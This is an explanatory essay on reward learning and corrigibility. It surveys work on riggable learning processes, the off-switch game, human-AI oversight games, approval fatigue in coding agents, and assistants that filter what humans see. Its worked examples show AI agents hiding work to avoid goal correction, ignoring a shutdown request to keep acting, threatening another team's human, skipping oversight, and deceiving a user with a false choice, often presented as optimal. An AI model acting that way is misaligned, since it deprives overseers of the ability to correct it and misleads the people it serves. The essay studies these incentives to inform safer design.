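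An agent that has made the swap has the goal of losing the game, whether it plays White or Black. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so against an equal opponent, and leaving draws aside, the swap raises the expected score from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The agent therefore reverses the goal that the coin was supposed to give it.

*Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier post, describes a more mundane case that seems more likely to come up. The agent can wait for a human to confirm which of two reward functions is right, or it can pick one at random. Either way, each function has probability 1/2. If waiting carries any penalty, an agent whose learning rule accepts both kinds of answer will pick at random and never hear from the human.

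### Why the two conditions nearly coincide

Every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable. Conservation of expected belief applies to the agent's beliefs about its environment, so the average reward function depends only on ξ and η, not on the agent's policy.

The converse holds with a qualification. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same expected reward function after every history and predicts the same observations, though they may have to enlarge the set of environments to do it.

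The construction is easiest to follow when the child finds all four pairs of answers equally likely. Before asking, the child's average reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" shifts it by ½R_B − ½R_D, and hearing "doctor" shifts it by the opposite amount. The construction gives each environment the starting average plus the shifts that both parents' answers would cause there. BB gets 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D, DD gets 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B, and the two mixed environments stay at ½R_B + ½R_D. A child who hears "banker" from the mother is in BB or BD with equal probability, and the average of their two reward functions is R_B, as it should be. The possible shifts from the father's unheard answer cancel out because unriggability requires the shifts from any one question to average zero. The proof repeats this for every action at every step.

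Sometimes the larger set has to include environments that nobody thinks are possible. Suppose both parents write their answers down, the child chooses whom to obey, and then both answers are revealed. BD would then need to have both R_B and R_D at once. The proof avoids this by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes the answers already written down.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive version, in which a ghost has its own opinion about the right career and possesses whichever parent is asked. The answers have the same probabilities as before, but they now depend on a single fact, the ghost's opinion. The two versions respond differently to new information. In the version without the ghost, suppose a diary raises the chance that the mother will say "banker" to 0.8, while the father's stays at 0.5. Asking her is then worth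 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 and asking him is still worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. Reading the ghost's diary would have changed the odds for both parents equally, so the process would have stayed unriggable. When an unriggable process doesn't depend on a single fact, its probabilities only happen to match, and true information tends to make them differ.

The equivalence implies that the chess agent would also lose on purpose under some uninfluenceable learning process, because two processes with the same expected reward functions have the same optimal policy. For example, suppose that a hidden fact settles whether White ought to win, and that the agent's swap changes which side it plays. Every history then has the same probability and leads to the same reward function as in the original game. The agent therefore still makes the swap and loses on purpose, even though it is learning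 about a fact it can't control.

A process can be uninfluenceable and still learn about the wrong fact. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with the riddle of two guards, one of whom always lies. An AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. It could pick a guard at random and believe the answer. The answer reveals a fact, because if the guard says "cake", either he is honest and humans prefer cake, or he lies and they prefer death. The post counts this as proper learning, although it gives the humans the opposite of what they want half the time. A more careful AI would first work out which guard is honest and ask only once it was certain, but this process is riggable. If the AI expects the honest guard to say "cake" and finds deaths easier to produce, it can stop investigating just short of certainty and never ask, or use the time to take control of the guard.

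A commenter on the post thought the whole approach was probably a dead end. The commenter imagined a learning process that always returns the same reward function, which counts the teacher's smiles. The agent can't change this goal, but it has a strong reason to drug the teacher. The commenter wanted further conditions that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment, as some of Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams do. "Dead end" seems too harsh, since counting smiles is a bad goal and a condition on learning can't repair a goal that the agent isn't learning. But the example shows that the word "uninfluenceable" can mislead, because it applies to the choice of reward function and not to the human.

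### Doing worse by every standard

Riggable processes have a stranger effect on behaviour. In the example where the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both reward functions.

| | Score by R_B | Score by R_D | Score the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9, by R_B |
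| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1, by R_D |

Asking the father is better by either standard. The child asks the mother anyway, because asking her also selects the standard that gives higher scores. Armstrong and colleagues call this "sacrificing reward with certainty", because the agent passes up a policy that was sure to score higher under every reward function it might learn.

The certainty matters because, as *Why we want unbiased learning processes* points out, a sensible agent may choose a plan that looks worse on average by every candidate reward function. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, and doing nothing scores 0 by both. The agent could instead find out which one is correct, then act to gain 1 by that function and lose 2 by the other. Judged by either function alone, this plan averages −0.5. It is still the right plan, because it always gains 1 by the function that turns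 out to be correct.

In the comments, a reader gave another example of the trap, in which an agent can either give a person heroin or ask whether they want it. If the agent gives the drug, it will see the person's ecstasy and adopt a reward function that assigns 5 to giving and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person will say no, and it will adopt one that assigns −1 to giving and 1 to asking. Asking scores 2 more than giving under both functions, but the agent gives the drug because it then gets 5 instead of 1. The reader wondered whether it would be enough to choose each action by the current estimate of the reward function and update only afterwards. The reply was that the current estimate already depends on what the agent has done. An agent that chooses this way may also see little point in asking, like the sandwich drone that scored every delivery by its present beliefs.

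An optimal agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some rival policy by every candidate reward function. Suppose it did. For each candidate, we can choose a threshold between the rival's lowest score and the chosen policy's highest. In the table above, 9.5 would work for R_B and 0.5 for R_D. The rival always scores above the threshold for whichever reward function the agent ends up learning, and the chosen policy always scores below it. In an unriggable process, the average threshold is the same for both policies, so the rival must have the higher expected score, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is optimal.

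If the child thinks all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the average pass mark is 5 whichever parent it asks. Asking the father is worth 5.5 and asking the mother is worth 4.5, so the child asks the father. If the child knows the answers, the average pass mark is 9.5 when it asks the mother and 0.5 when it asks the father, so the argument fails.

A riggable process may cause no visible harm with its actual reward functions. For example, without the 1-point penalty, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues therefore consider relabellings, which replace each reward function with another without changing the learning rule. A mixture of reward functions must become the same mixture of their replacements. The paper proves that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

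Half of this follows from the pass-mark argument, since relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable. The proof of the other half starts from the last point at which two actions lead to different average reward functions. It rewrites every candidate reward function to give 1 less after one action than after the other, and sets the levels so that the lower-reward action still brings the higher final score. For the child, the new R_B gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the new R_D gives −1 and 0. Asking the father is better by 1 under both. But asking the mother leads to R_B and a score of 1, while asking the father leads to R_D and a score of 0, so the child asks the mother.

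A riggable learning process can look harmless when tested with one set of rewards and still go wrong when the rewards change, even if the way it learns stays the same.

### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the example, in a gridworld four squares wide and three high. Money is one step north of the start and gives a reward of 10 under R_B. A stethoscope is one step south and gives a reward of 1 under R_D. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked either parent weights R_B and R_D equally.

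The agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. Each of the 36 states combined one of twelve squares with one of three possible beliefs. Each set-up ran 1,000 times. The standard agent followed whichever parent it asked first. A comparison agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if it walked straight to her. The experiment scored both agents against that goal, treating it as the true goal.

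| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score by its own count | Its true score | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
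| The parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the mother's answer is certain in advance, but the standard agent adopts R_B only after she has given it. The agent therefore takes five steps to go to her and back to the money, while the comparison agent takes one step to the money. The detour lowers the agent's total reward by 0.4 under both R_B and R_D, so this trained agent makes a sacrifice with certainty.

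When both parents would say "doctor", the agent scores higher by its own measure if it doesn't ask them. Asking would leave it with R_D, which gives at most 1. If it doesn't ask, it still counts half of R_B, and the money is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The agent behaves like the cake-or-death agent, and it shows that a process can be riggable even when the teachers agree, provided the agent can avoid learning from them. Q-learning doesn't model the parents or what they want. The agent learned not to ask because episodes without questions scored higher.

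In the third row, asking the father takes three steps in all and asking the mother takes five, so the agent saves 0.2 by going to the father. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the agent has pursued the wrong goal and its true score is −0.3. Its average true score is ½ × 5.2 + ½ × (−0.3) = 2.45. This counts as a loss only because the example stipulates that the mother is the right one to ask. Nothing in the gridworld makes her a better authority than the father, and if the designers trusted both equally, it would make sense to ask the nearer one. The result matters when one source is better than another but the learning rule treats them alike, as it might with a careful reviewer and a hurried one.

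### If people can change the process while it runs

Armstrong and colleagues concede at the end of the paper that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable". People change a system in response to what they see it do, so the system can influence those changes through its choice of actions.

Suppose an agent's designers will switch its goal from banking to medicine half the time if it works openly, but only one time in ten if it hides its work. As before, banking scores 10 under R_B and medicine scores 1 under R_D. If the agent scores itself by whichever goal it ends up with, its expected score is 5.5 when it works openly and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 when it hides its work, so it gains 3.6 by avoiding correction.

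A direct learner would treat the switch as evidence that medicine had been right from the start. Suppose medicine is right half the time, the designers catch every such case if the agent works openly, and the wrong career is worth nothing. Working openly is again worth 5.5. Hiding is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.1, because in four cases out of ten the agent goes into banking when medicine was right, so the agent works openly.

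The direct learner accepts any correction that counts as evidence under its likelihood. Its drawback is that if the likelihood itself is faulty, it uses that same faulty rule to interpret attempts to correct it. Engineers usually make a system correctable by ensuring that they can find and rewrite mistakes in its goal, but that ability makes the learning process riggable. Without it, they must get a great deal right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that even "ask a parent" needs a definition of "asking" and of "parent". They leave open whether there are "almost unriggable" compromises that would be easier to specify and modify.

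Slightly expanding what an agent can do may be enough to spoil a good learning process. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that lets users into the hidden part of a forum if they know the password. Prompting users for the password causes no problem. But if the bot can also send them its own messages, and is rewarded when they enter the right password, it has a reason to tell them the password while pretending to ask for it.

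In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, the post's author said that almost all learning processes involving human interaction have problems of this kind, and that CIRL avoids them in principle but not in practice. A robot that updates correctly has an uninfluenceable learning process, because θ never changes during an assistance game. But someone has to supply the correct update rule, so the likelihood problem remains.

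### When the teacher belongs to someone else

An agent can also gain by steering a learning process that isn't its own. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, describe two teams that make vaccines, each consisting of a human and an AI assistant. There are two types of vaccine. Each team's reward is

θ × (vaccines of type one) + (1 − θ) × (vaccines of type two)

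and the teams have different values of θ, known only to their humans. The humans state which type they prefer, and then each assistant makes either 90 of one type or 50 of each, as in the example with paperclips and staples. One of the AIs can also commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines.

Suppose θ is 0.9 for the team with the threatening AI and 0.1 for the other team, the target. If the target's human reveals their preference, the target's assistant makes 90 of type two, which are worth 81 to the target and 9 to the threatening team. If the AI threatens to destroy everything unless the human hides their preference, the human does better to give in. The target's assistant then learns nothing, falls back on a uniform prior and makes 50 of each type, worth 50 to both teams. The threatening team therefore gains 41 from the threat, while the target loses 31.

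Ward's 2021 slides of the same title trace the incentive along a causal path from the manipulating AI's decision to the other human's behaviour, then to what that human's assistant does, and finally to the manipulating team's reward. The incentive can arise without a fault in either assistant's learning process. The manipulating AI may be a good direct learner, faithful to its own human, because it learns nothing about its own goal from the other human's words. Those words matter to it only because they affect what the other assistant will do.

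The target's assistant can't fully protect itself by taking possible manipulation into account. In a forum post on the work, Ward (2022) proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and doesn't care which people behave in which way, then the person's behaviour reveals nothing about their values. This holds even if no manipulation takes place, as long as the observer can't tell whether it has. In practice, less information may be lost, since few manipulators have that much control.

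People can distort what a shared AI learns from them even if the AI does nothing to influence them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who misreport their judgements to pull a system towards their own preferences. It shows that under existing RLHF algorithms, one such labeller can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with the group's welfare. It also shows that any algorithm that removes the labellers' reason to lie performs, in the worst case, k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of labellers.

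For the vaccine game, Ward and colleagues propose that assistants assume all humans want similar things. The other human's statement then becomes evidence about the AI's own goal, and an AI that silences that human loses that evidence. They require the two values of θ to lie within 1/18 of each other, a bound that follows from the payoffs. Making 90 of type one is worth 90θ and making 50 of each is worth 50, so the mixed batch is better whenever θ is below 5/9, which is 1/18 above one half. If the two humans name different types, one θ is above a half and the other below it, so a gap of at most 1/18 puts both close enough to a half for the mixed batch to be best. The AI can work this out only if it hears both humans.

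The assumption is false for teams with values of 0.9 and 0.1, which have the most to gain from a threat, and it works best for teams with the least to gain. Ward and colleagues list other weaknesses: influence may be worth more than information even when the assumption is true, a threat may itself be informative, and the AI may turn to interrogation, as a direct learner might.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that the remedy is temporary at best, because once the AI has learned all it can about its own reward function, it no longer needs the other human's honest answer and the manipulation starts. Ward agreed that this was a problem and was not sure about endorsing the assumption. An AI might behave well for longer if it stayed uncertain for longer, for instance because people's preferences changed over time. But Ward had found no more robust solution, and thought that in a world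 with many agents, they would have incentives to manipulate one another.

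## How does the agent choose what to ask, when to ask and what to show the human?

A direct learner gains from informative answers but not from merely convenient ones, so it still has a reason to influence what people tell it. This influence is often what people would want from an assistant. In the flattery example, people approved 90 percent of good plans and 20 percent of bad ones, and asking plainly gave the agent an expected score of 3.5. If the agent explains the plan's side effects first, and the approval rates become 95 and 5 percent, its expected score rises to 4.5.

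The same reasoning can favour pressuring the person. For the off-switch robot with the +10/−10 plan, acting at once is worth 2 and acting on a reliable answer is worth 6. If a polite question gets an answer only half the time, asking politely is worth 4 on average. If the robot can instead insist until the person answers, and the person's annoyance counts as a loss of 1, insisting is worth 5. The robot would stay polite if that loss were greater than 2. But if the plan's stakes were a hundred times larger, it would insist unless the loss were greater than 200.

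So even a learner that gives people's distress the correct weight will press them harder for information as its decisions become more important. A learner whose candidate reward functions leave distress out will press them over trivial matters too. Threats make some evidence less reliable, and a learner with a sensible likelihood function will discount what people say under duress. It has no such reason to discount what it finds by reading their messages, so it may have a stronger incentive to observe people covertly than to interrogate them openly.

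### What a question is worth

For the +10/−10 plan and a rational human, the value of a question depends only on how confident the robot is.

| Belief that the plan is good | Best choice without asking | Ask and abide by the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

If a question costs 1 in the person's time, the robot will ask only when its belief lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

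Whether the robot consults the person can therefore depend on the order in which it gathers evidence. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.6 and can read the person's old messages without a penalty, which will move its belief to either 0.95 or 0.05. The probability of moving to 0.95 is 0.61, because the robot's expected belief after reading must equal 0.6. In both cases, asking a question would then add only 0.5 to its expected score, which is less than the penalty for asking. The robot therefore goes ahead or gives up without asking, and its expected score is 5.5, compared with 5 if it had asked first.

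The robot doesn't ask because it judges that the answer isn't worth the interruption, and it hasn't hidden or distorted anything. The gridworld agent, by contrast, avoided its parents because an answer would have replaced its goal. If the robot's beliefs are calibrated, the person has little reason to object. But the robot estimates what a question is worth from the same beliefs that the answer would test. If the plans it gives a 0.95 probability of being good are good only 70 percent of the time, the answer is really worth 3, and the robot still doesn't ask.

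Asking a question has downsides beyond the time it takes to answer. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing instructions, lists the interruption itself, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. An ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs these downsides.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) carries out this calculation for agents that can search for a missing fact, ask for it, or get on with other work. For example, a purchasing agent may need to know the longest delivery time its manager will accept, and past orders may or may not contain the answer. In one case, a search costs 0.1, each period of delay costs 1, and the manager is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do asks at once if notifying the manager costs 1.5 or less. It asks after three failed searches if notifying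 costs 8, and after six if notifying costs 60.

Wang and colleagues show that when an agent has other work to do, it can be better to ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while the agent works, whereas a search would hold the work up. In another of their cases, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when a single unit of work is added. They conclude that agents should not be judged only by how rarely they ask.

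When several agents share one person, a question's priority also depends on the other questions in the queue. Wang and colleagues give an example with an urgent task A, whose answer is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose answer probably isn't. The person should answer A first. But if a third task needs an answer that only the person can give, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search the records, since the search will probably succeed and leave the person free. So whether the person gets a say in one task can depend on unrelated tasks.

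In this model, a successful search always finds the right answer. That assumption is reasonable for a delivery time in an old order, but less so for what a person wants now.

### Asking before it is too late

While an agent searches or works, it may also take steps it can't undo. If half of the robot's plan is already irreversible, a question that was worth 4 at the start is now worth at most 2.

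Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this loss in trained agents. They took 84 task variants with a piece of information missing and supplied it at fixed points during the agent's work, whether or not the agent had asked. The figures below are for short tasks that require software tools, and give the average chance that an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

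| When the information arrived | What to produce was missing | Which data to use was missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Information about the goal loses most of its value very early, because nearly everything the agent does depends on it. The value of information about data falls more gradually, because agents can work out some of the missing facts by exploring, and a late correction can do more harm than good. Gulati and colleagues say that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. But in their results on code repair, telling the agent about a missing constraint at the 90 percent mark still raised success from 0.56 to 0.68. Some groups are also small, with as few as five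 pairs of model and task.

In a further 300 sessions, the agents could ask questions on their own initiative. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, with its first question coming on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models date from late 2025 and now have successors.

A simulated user would have given the missing fact to any model that asked, so an agent maximising its score would have asked early. The sessions in which a model never asked are therefore better evidence of poor judgement about questions than of a strategy for avoiding them.

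In ordinary use, by contrast, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, a report on Anthropic's study of millions of interactions. Darwin AI, a software vendor that summarised the same study, says the most common reason for pausing, at 35 percent, is to have the user choose between approaches. Vague requests account for 13 percent. In many of these pauses, then, the agent has already decided which options the user will see.

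### A hundred rounds instead of one

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so a robot that shuts down gives up nothing later. Suppose instead that the game lasts 100 rounds. The robot proposes plan A, and the person, who can only reply "go ahead" or "shut down", tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that A is bad. But it also has a plan B, which it believes has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 in every round.

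If the robot shuts down, it scores 0 from then on. If it sits out the rest of the round and proposes B in the next, it has a 0.6 chance of earning 10 in each of the 99 remaining rounds, so its expected score is 594. The optimal robot therefore ignores the shutdown request to keep learning. It does respect the veto on A. The person has only two possible replies, so a shutdown request is their only way to reject A, and the robot treats the request only as a rejection of A.

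Adding a third reply, "wait", restores compliance. A person who dislikes A but sees promise in some other plan will now say "wait", so the robot can infer from a request to shut down that nothing it could do would be worth doing. It then loses nothing by obeying, though it is indifferent if its best remaining option is worth exactly 0. This fix also requires the person to know the value of plans that the robot hasn't yet proposed.

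In longer games the robot makes longer plans, which people misjudge more often. Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad plan −10 and a stopped plan 0, and a person stops every bad plan but also stops one good plan in ten by mistake. If the robot is 95% sure its plan is good, asking and following the answer is worth 8.55 on average, while acting at once is worth 9, so the robot no longer asks.

One remedy is to have the robot seek approval for small steps that are easy to judge. A household robot would check with its owner before picking up a mug and again before rinsing a plate. If each question carries a penalty, an optimal robot will skip questions about steps it is fairly sure of, and each time it does, the owner loses a chance to stop it. Small steps are also not always easy to judge. For example, nobody could tell what a program is about to do by approving each bit it sends over a network.

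Human error does little damage if the robot knows exactly how the person errs, because it can allow for the errors, just as the consistent agent allowed for flattery. It is more dangerous for the robot to be wrong about how the person errs. For example, a robot convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may interpret a request for chocolate as embarrassment about having plain tastes.

A robot that sits out a round or skips a question about a mug fails only mildly. It may make sense to treat openness to correction as a matter of degree and look for designs that fail only mildly. But people in an assistance game can't correct the robot's likelihood, and no result guarantees that a robot with a bad likelihood will fail mildly.

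### When both sides can save effort

The human can also save effort by not checking. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the AI's decision to ask together with the human's decision to check. At each step, a trained AI system whose behavior is fixed proposes an action. An added control layer chooses either to play, which carries out the action, or to ask. At the same time, the human chooses either to trust or to oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. If the AI plays, the human can't override it, even when overseeing. Overman and Bayati rule out such overrides to study what would make an agent defer voluntarily.

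Their main theorem says that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the human doesn't lose by it. It needs two conditions:

- The game must be a Markov potential game. This means that there is one shared quantity that rises or falls by exactly as much as either player gains or loses when that player alone changes strategy.
- The human must not benefit from being asked, apart from any effect on the shared quantity. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

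If the AI gains by asking less, the shared quantity must have risen by the same amount. The human's score is the shared quantity plus a remainder. Under the ask-burden assumption, the remainder does not fall, so the human's score rises by at least as much as the AI's.

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. In one experiment, Overman and Bayati subtract 50 from both players' rewards for an unsafe action and 0.1 for each question or check. The theorem is then trivial, because whatever is good for the AI is good for the human by definition. But designers must specify in advance which actions are unsafe, which is difficult and is the kind of work value learning was meant to avoid. Overman and Bayati accept this because they treat their conditions as a specification for designers and do not try to learn the human's values.

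The paper also shows that if each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, a switch that benefits the AI can reduce the human's total discounted reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that bound is 40, nearly the penalty for an unsafe action.

With the experiment's penalties, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4 percent, ignoring any detour. But a check requires both players. If the human never oversees, asking incurs a 0.1 penalty and changes nothing, and if the AI never asks, overseeing is just as useless. Playing and trusting everywhere can therefore be stable, even in dangerous places. The theory guarantees that players who learn separately will approach a stable pair of strategies, but not necessarily the best one.

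In the experiments they did find good ones. The first experiment used a gridworld in which, after the agent was trained, lava appeared on its usual route. The overseer knew nothing about the goal and could only substitute a random safe move. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15 percent to zero, and by the end both players intervened on about 28 percent of steps.

The second used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant works from vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without knowing which guests or for how long. After training, the assistant asked at 99.4 percent of the risky points and 3.9 percent of the safe ones. Another language model played the human. It was trained with a penalty whenever a miss led to a safety violation, and it oversaw 99.8 percent of the risky points.

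### How carefully people read requests

Real people are less attentive. Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The software blog Hyrax reports that human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, in the company's measurements. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That may be right, but plans are often drafts, so people could be rejecting them more often because they need more changes.

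These rates greatly reduce the value of asking. Suppose the robot again has the +10/−10 plan and a belief of 0.6 that it is good, and the human never blocks a good plan but catches only some of the bad ones. The value of asking is then the catch rate times 4, the expected loss from bad plans. Asking is worth 4 with a perfect reader, about 0.7 with a tester early in a session, and 0.2 with a tester who has already seen 50 prompts. If asking has a penalty of 0.5, a robot that accounts for this will ask at the start of the session and act without asking later.

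A learner that accurately modeled how often people approve good and bad plans would also treat approval as weak evidence. If people catch 13.6 percent of bad plans, their approval raises the learner's probability that a plan is good only from 0.60 to 0.63. A learner that assumed people read carefully would become far too confident. The fatigue figures are also a reason not to ask for approval of many small steps, since a long series of prompts tires people.

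Developers have responded by asking people less often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes replacing permission prompts with a classifier, a model that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Hyrax, it blocked 89 percent of the commands that the testers had seen. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still misses 11 percent. Cursor's developers report that a similar mode in their coding tool interrupts the user in only about 7 percent of chats. People may read these rarer questions more carefully, but a model now selects which ones they see.

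### Showing people less

An assistant can also change what people see before they answer. Emmons and colleagues ask when an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would interfere with what the human observes.

Sometimes the assistant has an incentive to reveal more. In one of the paper's examples, it tries to install a software package on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which scores +1 if the package is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would score −0.5 on average, so the human doesn't run it and scores 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation, for an average score of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging back on, even though this exposes its failures.

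Emmons and colleagues generalise this result. If the assistant knows nothing that the human can't observe, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant doesn't interfere. Their proof relies on the fact that a human can always ignore extra information and act as before.

The theorem doesn't apply when the assistant knows something the human doesn't. In the next example, the human asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. Of the ten versions, some are unavailable and some are incompatible with the machine's other software. The assistant knows which are compatible but can communicate only by removing versions from the list. Suppose four are available and only one of these is compatible. A human who chooses at random from all four has a one in four chance of picking the compatible version. If the assistant removes the other three,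 the human is certain to pick it. Every optimal pair of strategies in this game requires the assistant to interfere.

Emmons and colleagues reconcile this with the principle that information never hurts by distinguishing a single action from the assistant's whole policy. Removing versions tells the human less if the human doesn't know why they are missing. But a human who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Every such game has an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant does not interfere at the level of policies.

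A human who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even if the assistant interferes, so Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception. But in their example, a human who takes the list at face value also chooses the right version, while falsely believing that the missing ones are unavailable. If the assistant is wrong about compatibility, that person won't see the version that would have worked or know that there is anything to correct.

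The assistant doesn't need to remove versions if it can tell the human which ones are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove this for any game in which the assistant can send the human unlimited messages without penalty. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

### Testing people with a false choice

The assistant may also need to learn from the human. In another example, a person is choosing between two computers in a cluster. Both are built around ordinary processors, one from Intel and one from AMD. The person cares a little about the brand and a lot about whether a machine specialises in graphics chips or ordinary processors. The assistant knows neither preference, and will later choose a machine for the person on its own.

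If the assistant describes the machines honestly, the person picks their favourite brand and reveals nothing about the stronger preference. The assistant can instead make one of the machines look as if it specialises in graphics chips. The choice then reveals the stronger preference, but the person may end up with the wrong brand.

In Emmons and colleagues' formal version, the right brand is worth 1 now and the right type of machine is worth 10 later. If each preference is equally likely to go either way, honesty is worth 1 + 5 = 6 on average and the false choice is worth 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. An optimal assistant therefore deceives the person about the machines, because this serves them better later, though slightly worse now.

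A sufficiently cooperative human could prevent this. The human and the assistant might share a convention that choosing the first machine means "I prefer graphics chips", whatever the machines really are. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since people seldom use their own purchases as a code. They prove that in every optimal pair of strategies for this game, either the assistant interferes or the human gives up immediate reward to signal their preferences. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help, because the assistant lacks information that only the human has. If both can communicate freely, the assistant doesn't need to interfere, even when the human chooses straightforwardly and takes what they see at face value.

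The assistant could ask the person directly instead of offering a false choice. Emmons and colleagues agree that this is reasonable for one decision, but they have in mind an assistant that makes many, where constant questions would be a burden. The false choice is attractive because it gets an answer without appearing to ask a question. But it does so without the person's consent, and someone who discovered the trick might stop trusting any choice the assistant offered. The example has no later rounds, so it leaves out how this loss of trust would affect the assistant.

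### Making a decision easier

Even when neither the assistant nor the human has private information, the assistant may withhold information because of how people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues consider a person choosing between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual page identifies the better setting and gives its exact value. A short summary only identifies the better setting, so its expected value remains 4.

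The person is Boltzmann rational, so errors become rarer as the gap between the options grows. With the noise level set so that a gap of 1 leads to the right choice 73 percent of the time, the results are:

- After reading the summary, the person always faces a gap of 4 and chooses correctly 98 percent of the time. This is worth about 3.93.
- After reading the full page, the person almost never makes a mistake when the gap is 7, but chooses wrongly 27 percent of the time when it is 1. This is worth about 3.86.

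The assistant therefore shows the summary. In Emmons and colleagues' calculation, the summary does better only because it keeps the person from finding out that the choice sometimes hardly matters. They explain the result by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual page, but the calculation doesn't include reading difficulty.

The effect can reverse if the same person chooses much more randomly. When a gap of 1 leads to the right choice only 52 percent of the time, the full page is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39. Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information never lowers the expected score if the chooser is sufficiently noisy. If the chooser is sufficiently precise, extra information lowers the score when it reveals only how much better the best option is. The incentive to simplify is therefore strongest for people who already choose fairly well, which is the opposite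 of what one might expect. These results depend on the Boltzmann model, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to later work.

### How much should an assistant hide?

Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation in which hiding something passes on the assistant's knowledge but takes away some of the human's. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one quality of each product. The assistant sees the other quality of some or all of them and can hide products from the human. The human then chooses among the rest using only the quality they can see.

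The trade-off is easiest to see when the human is perfectly rational and the assistant sees its quality for all five products. The averages then follow from the properties of random draws.

| Products hidden | Average of the quality the human sees | Average of the quality the assistant sees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| The worst two | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| All but the best one | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.33 |

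If the assistant hides two products, its knowledge and the human's both affect the choice, whereas hiding four makes the choice for the human without using what the human knows. If the assistant can't see any qualities, it can only hide products at random, and hiding two would reduce the total to 1.25.

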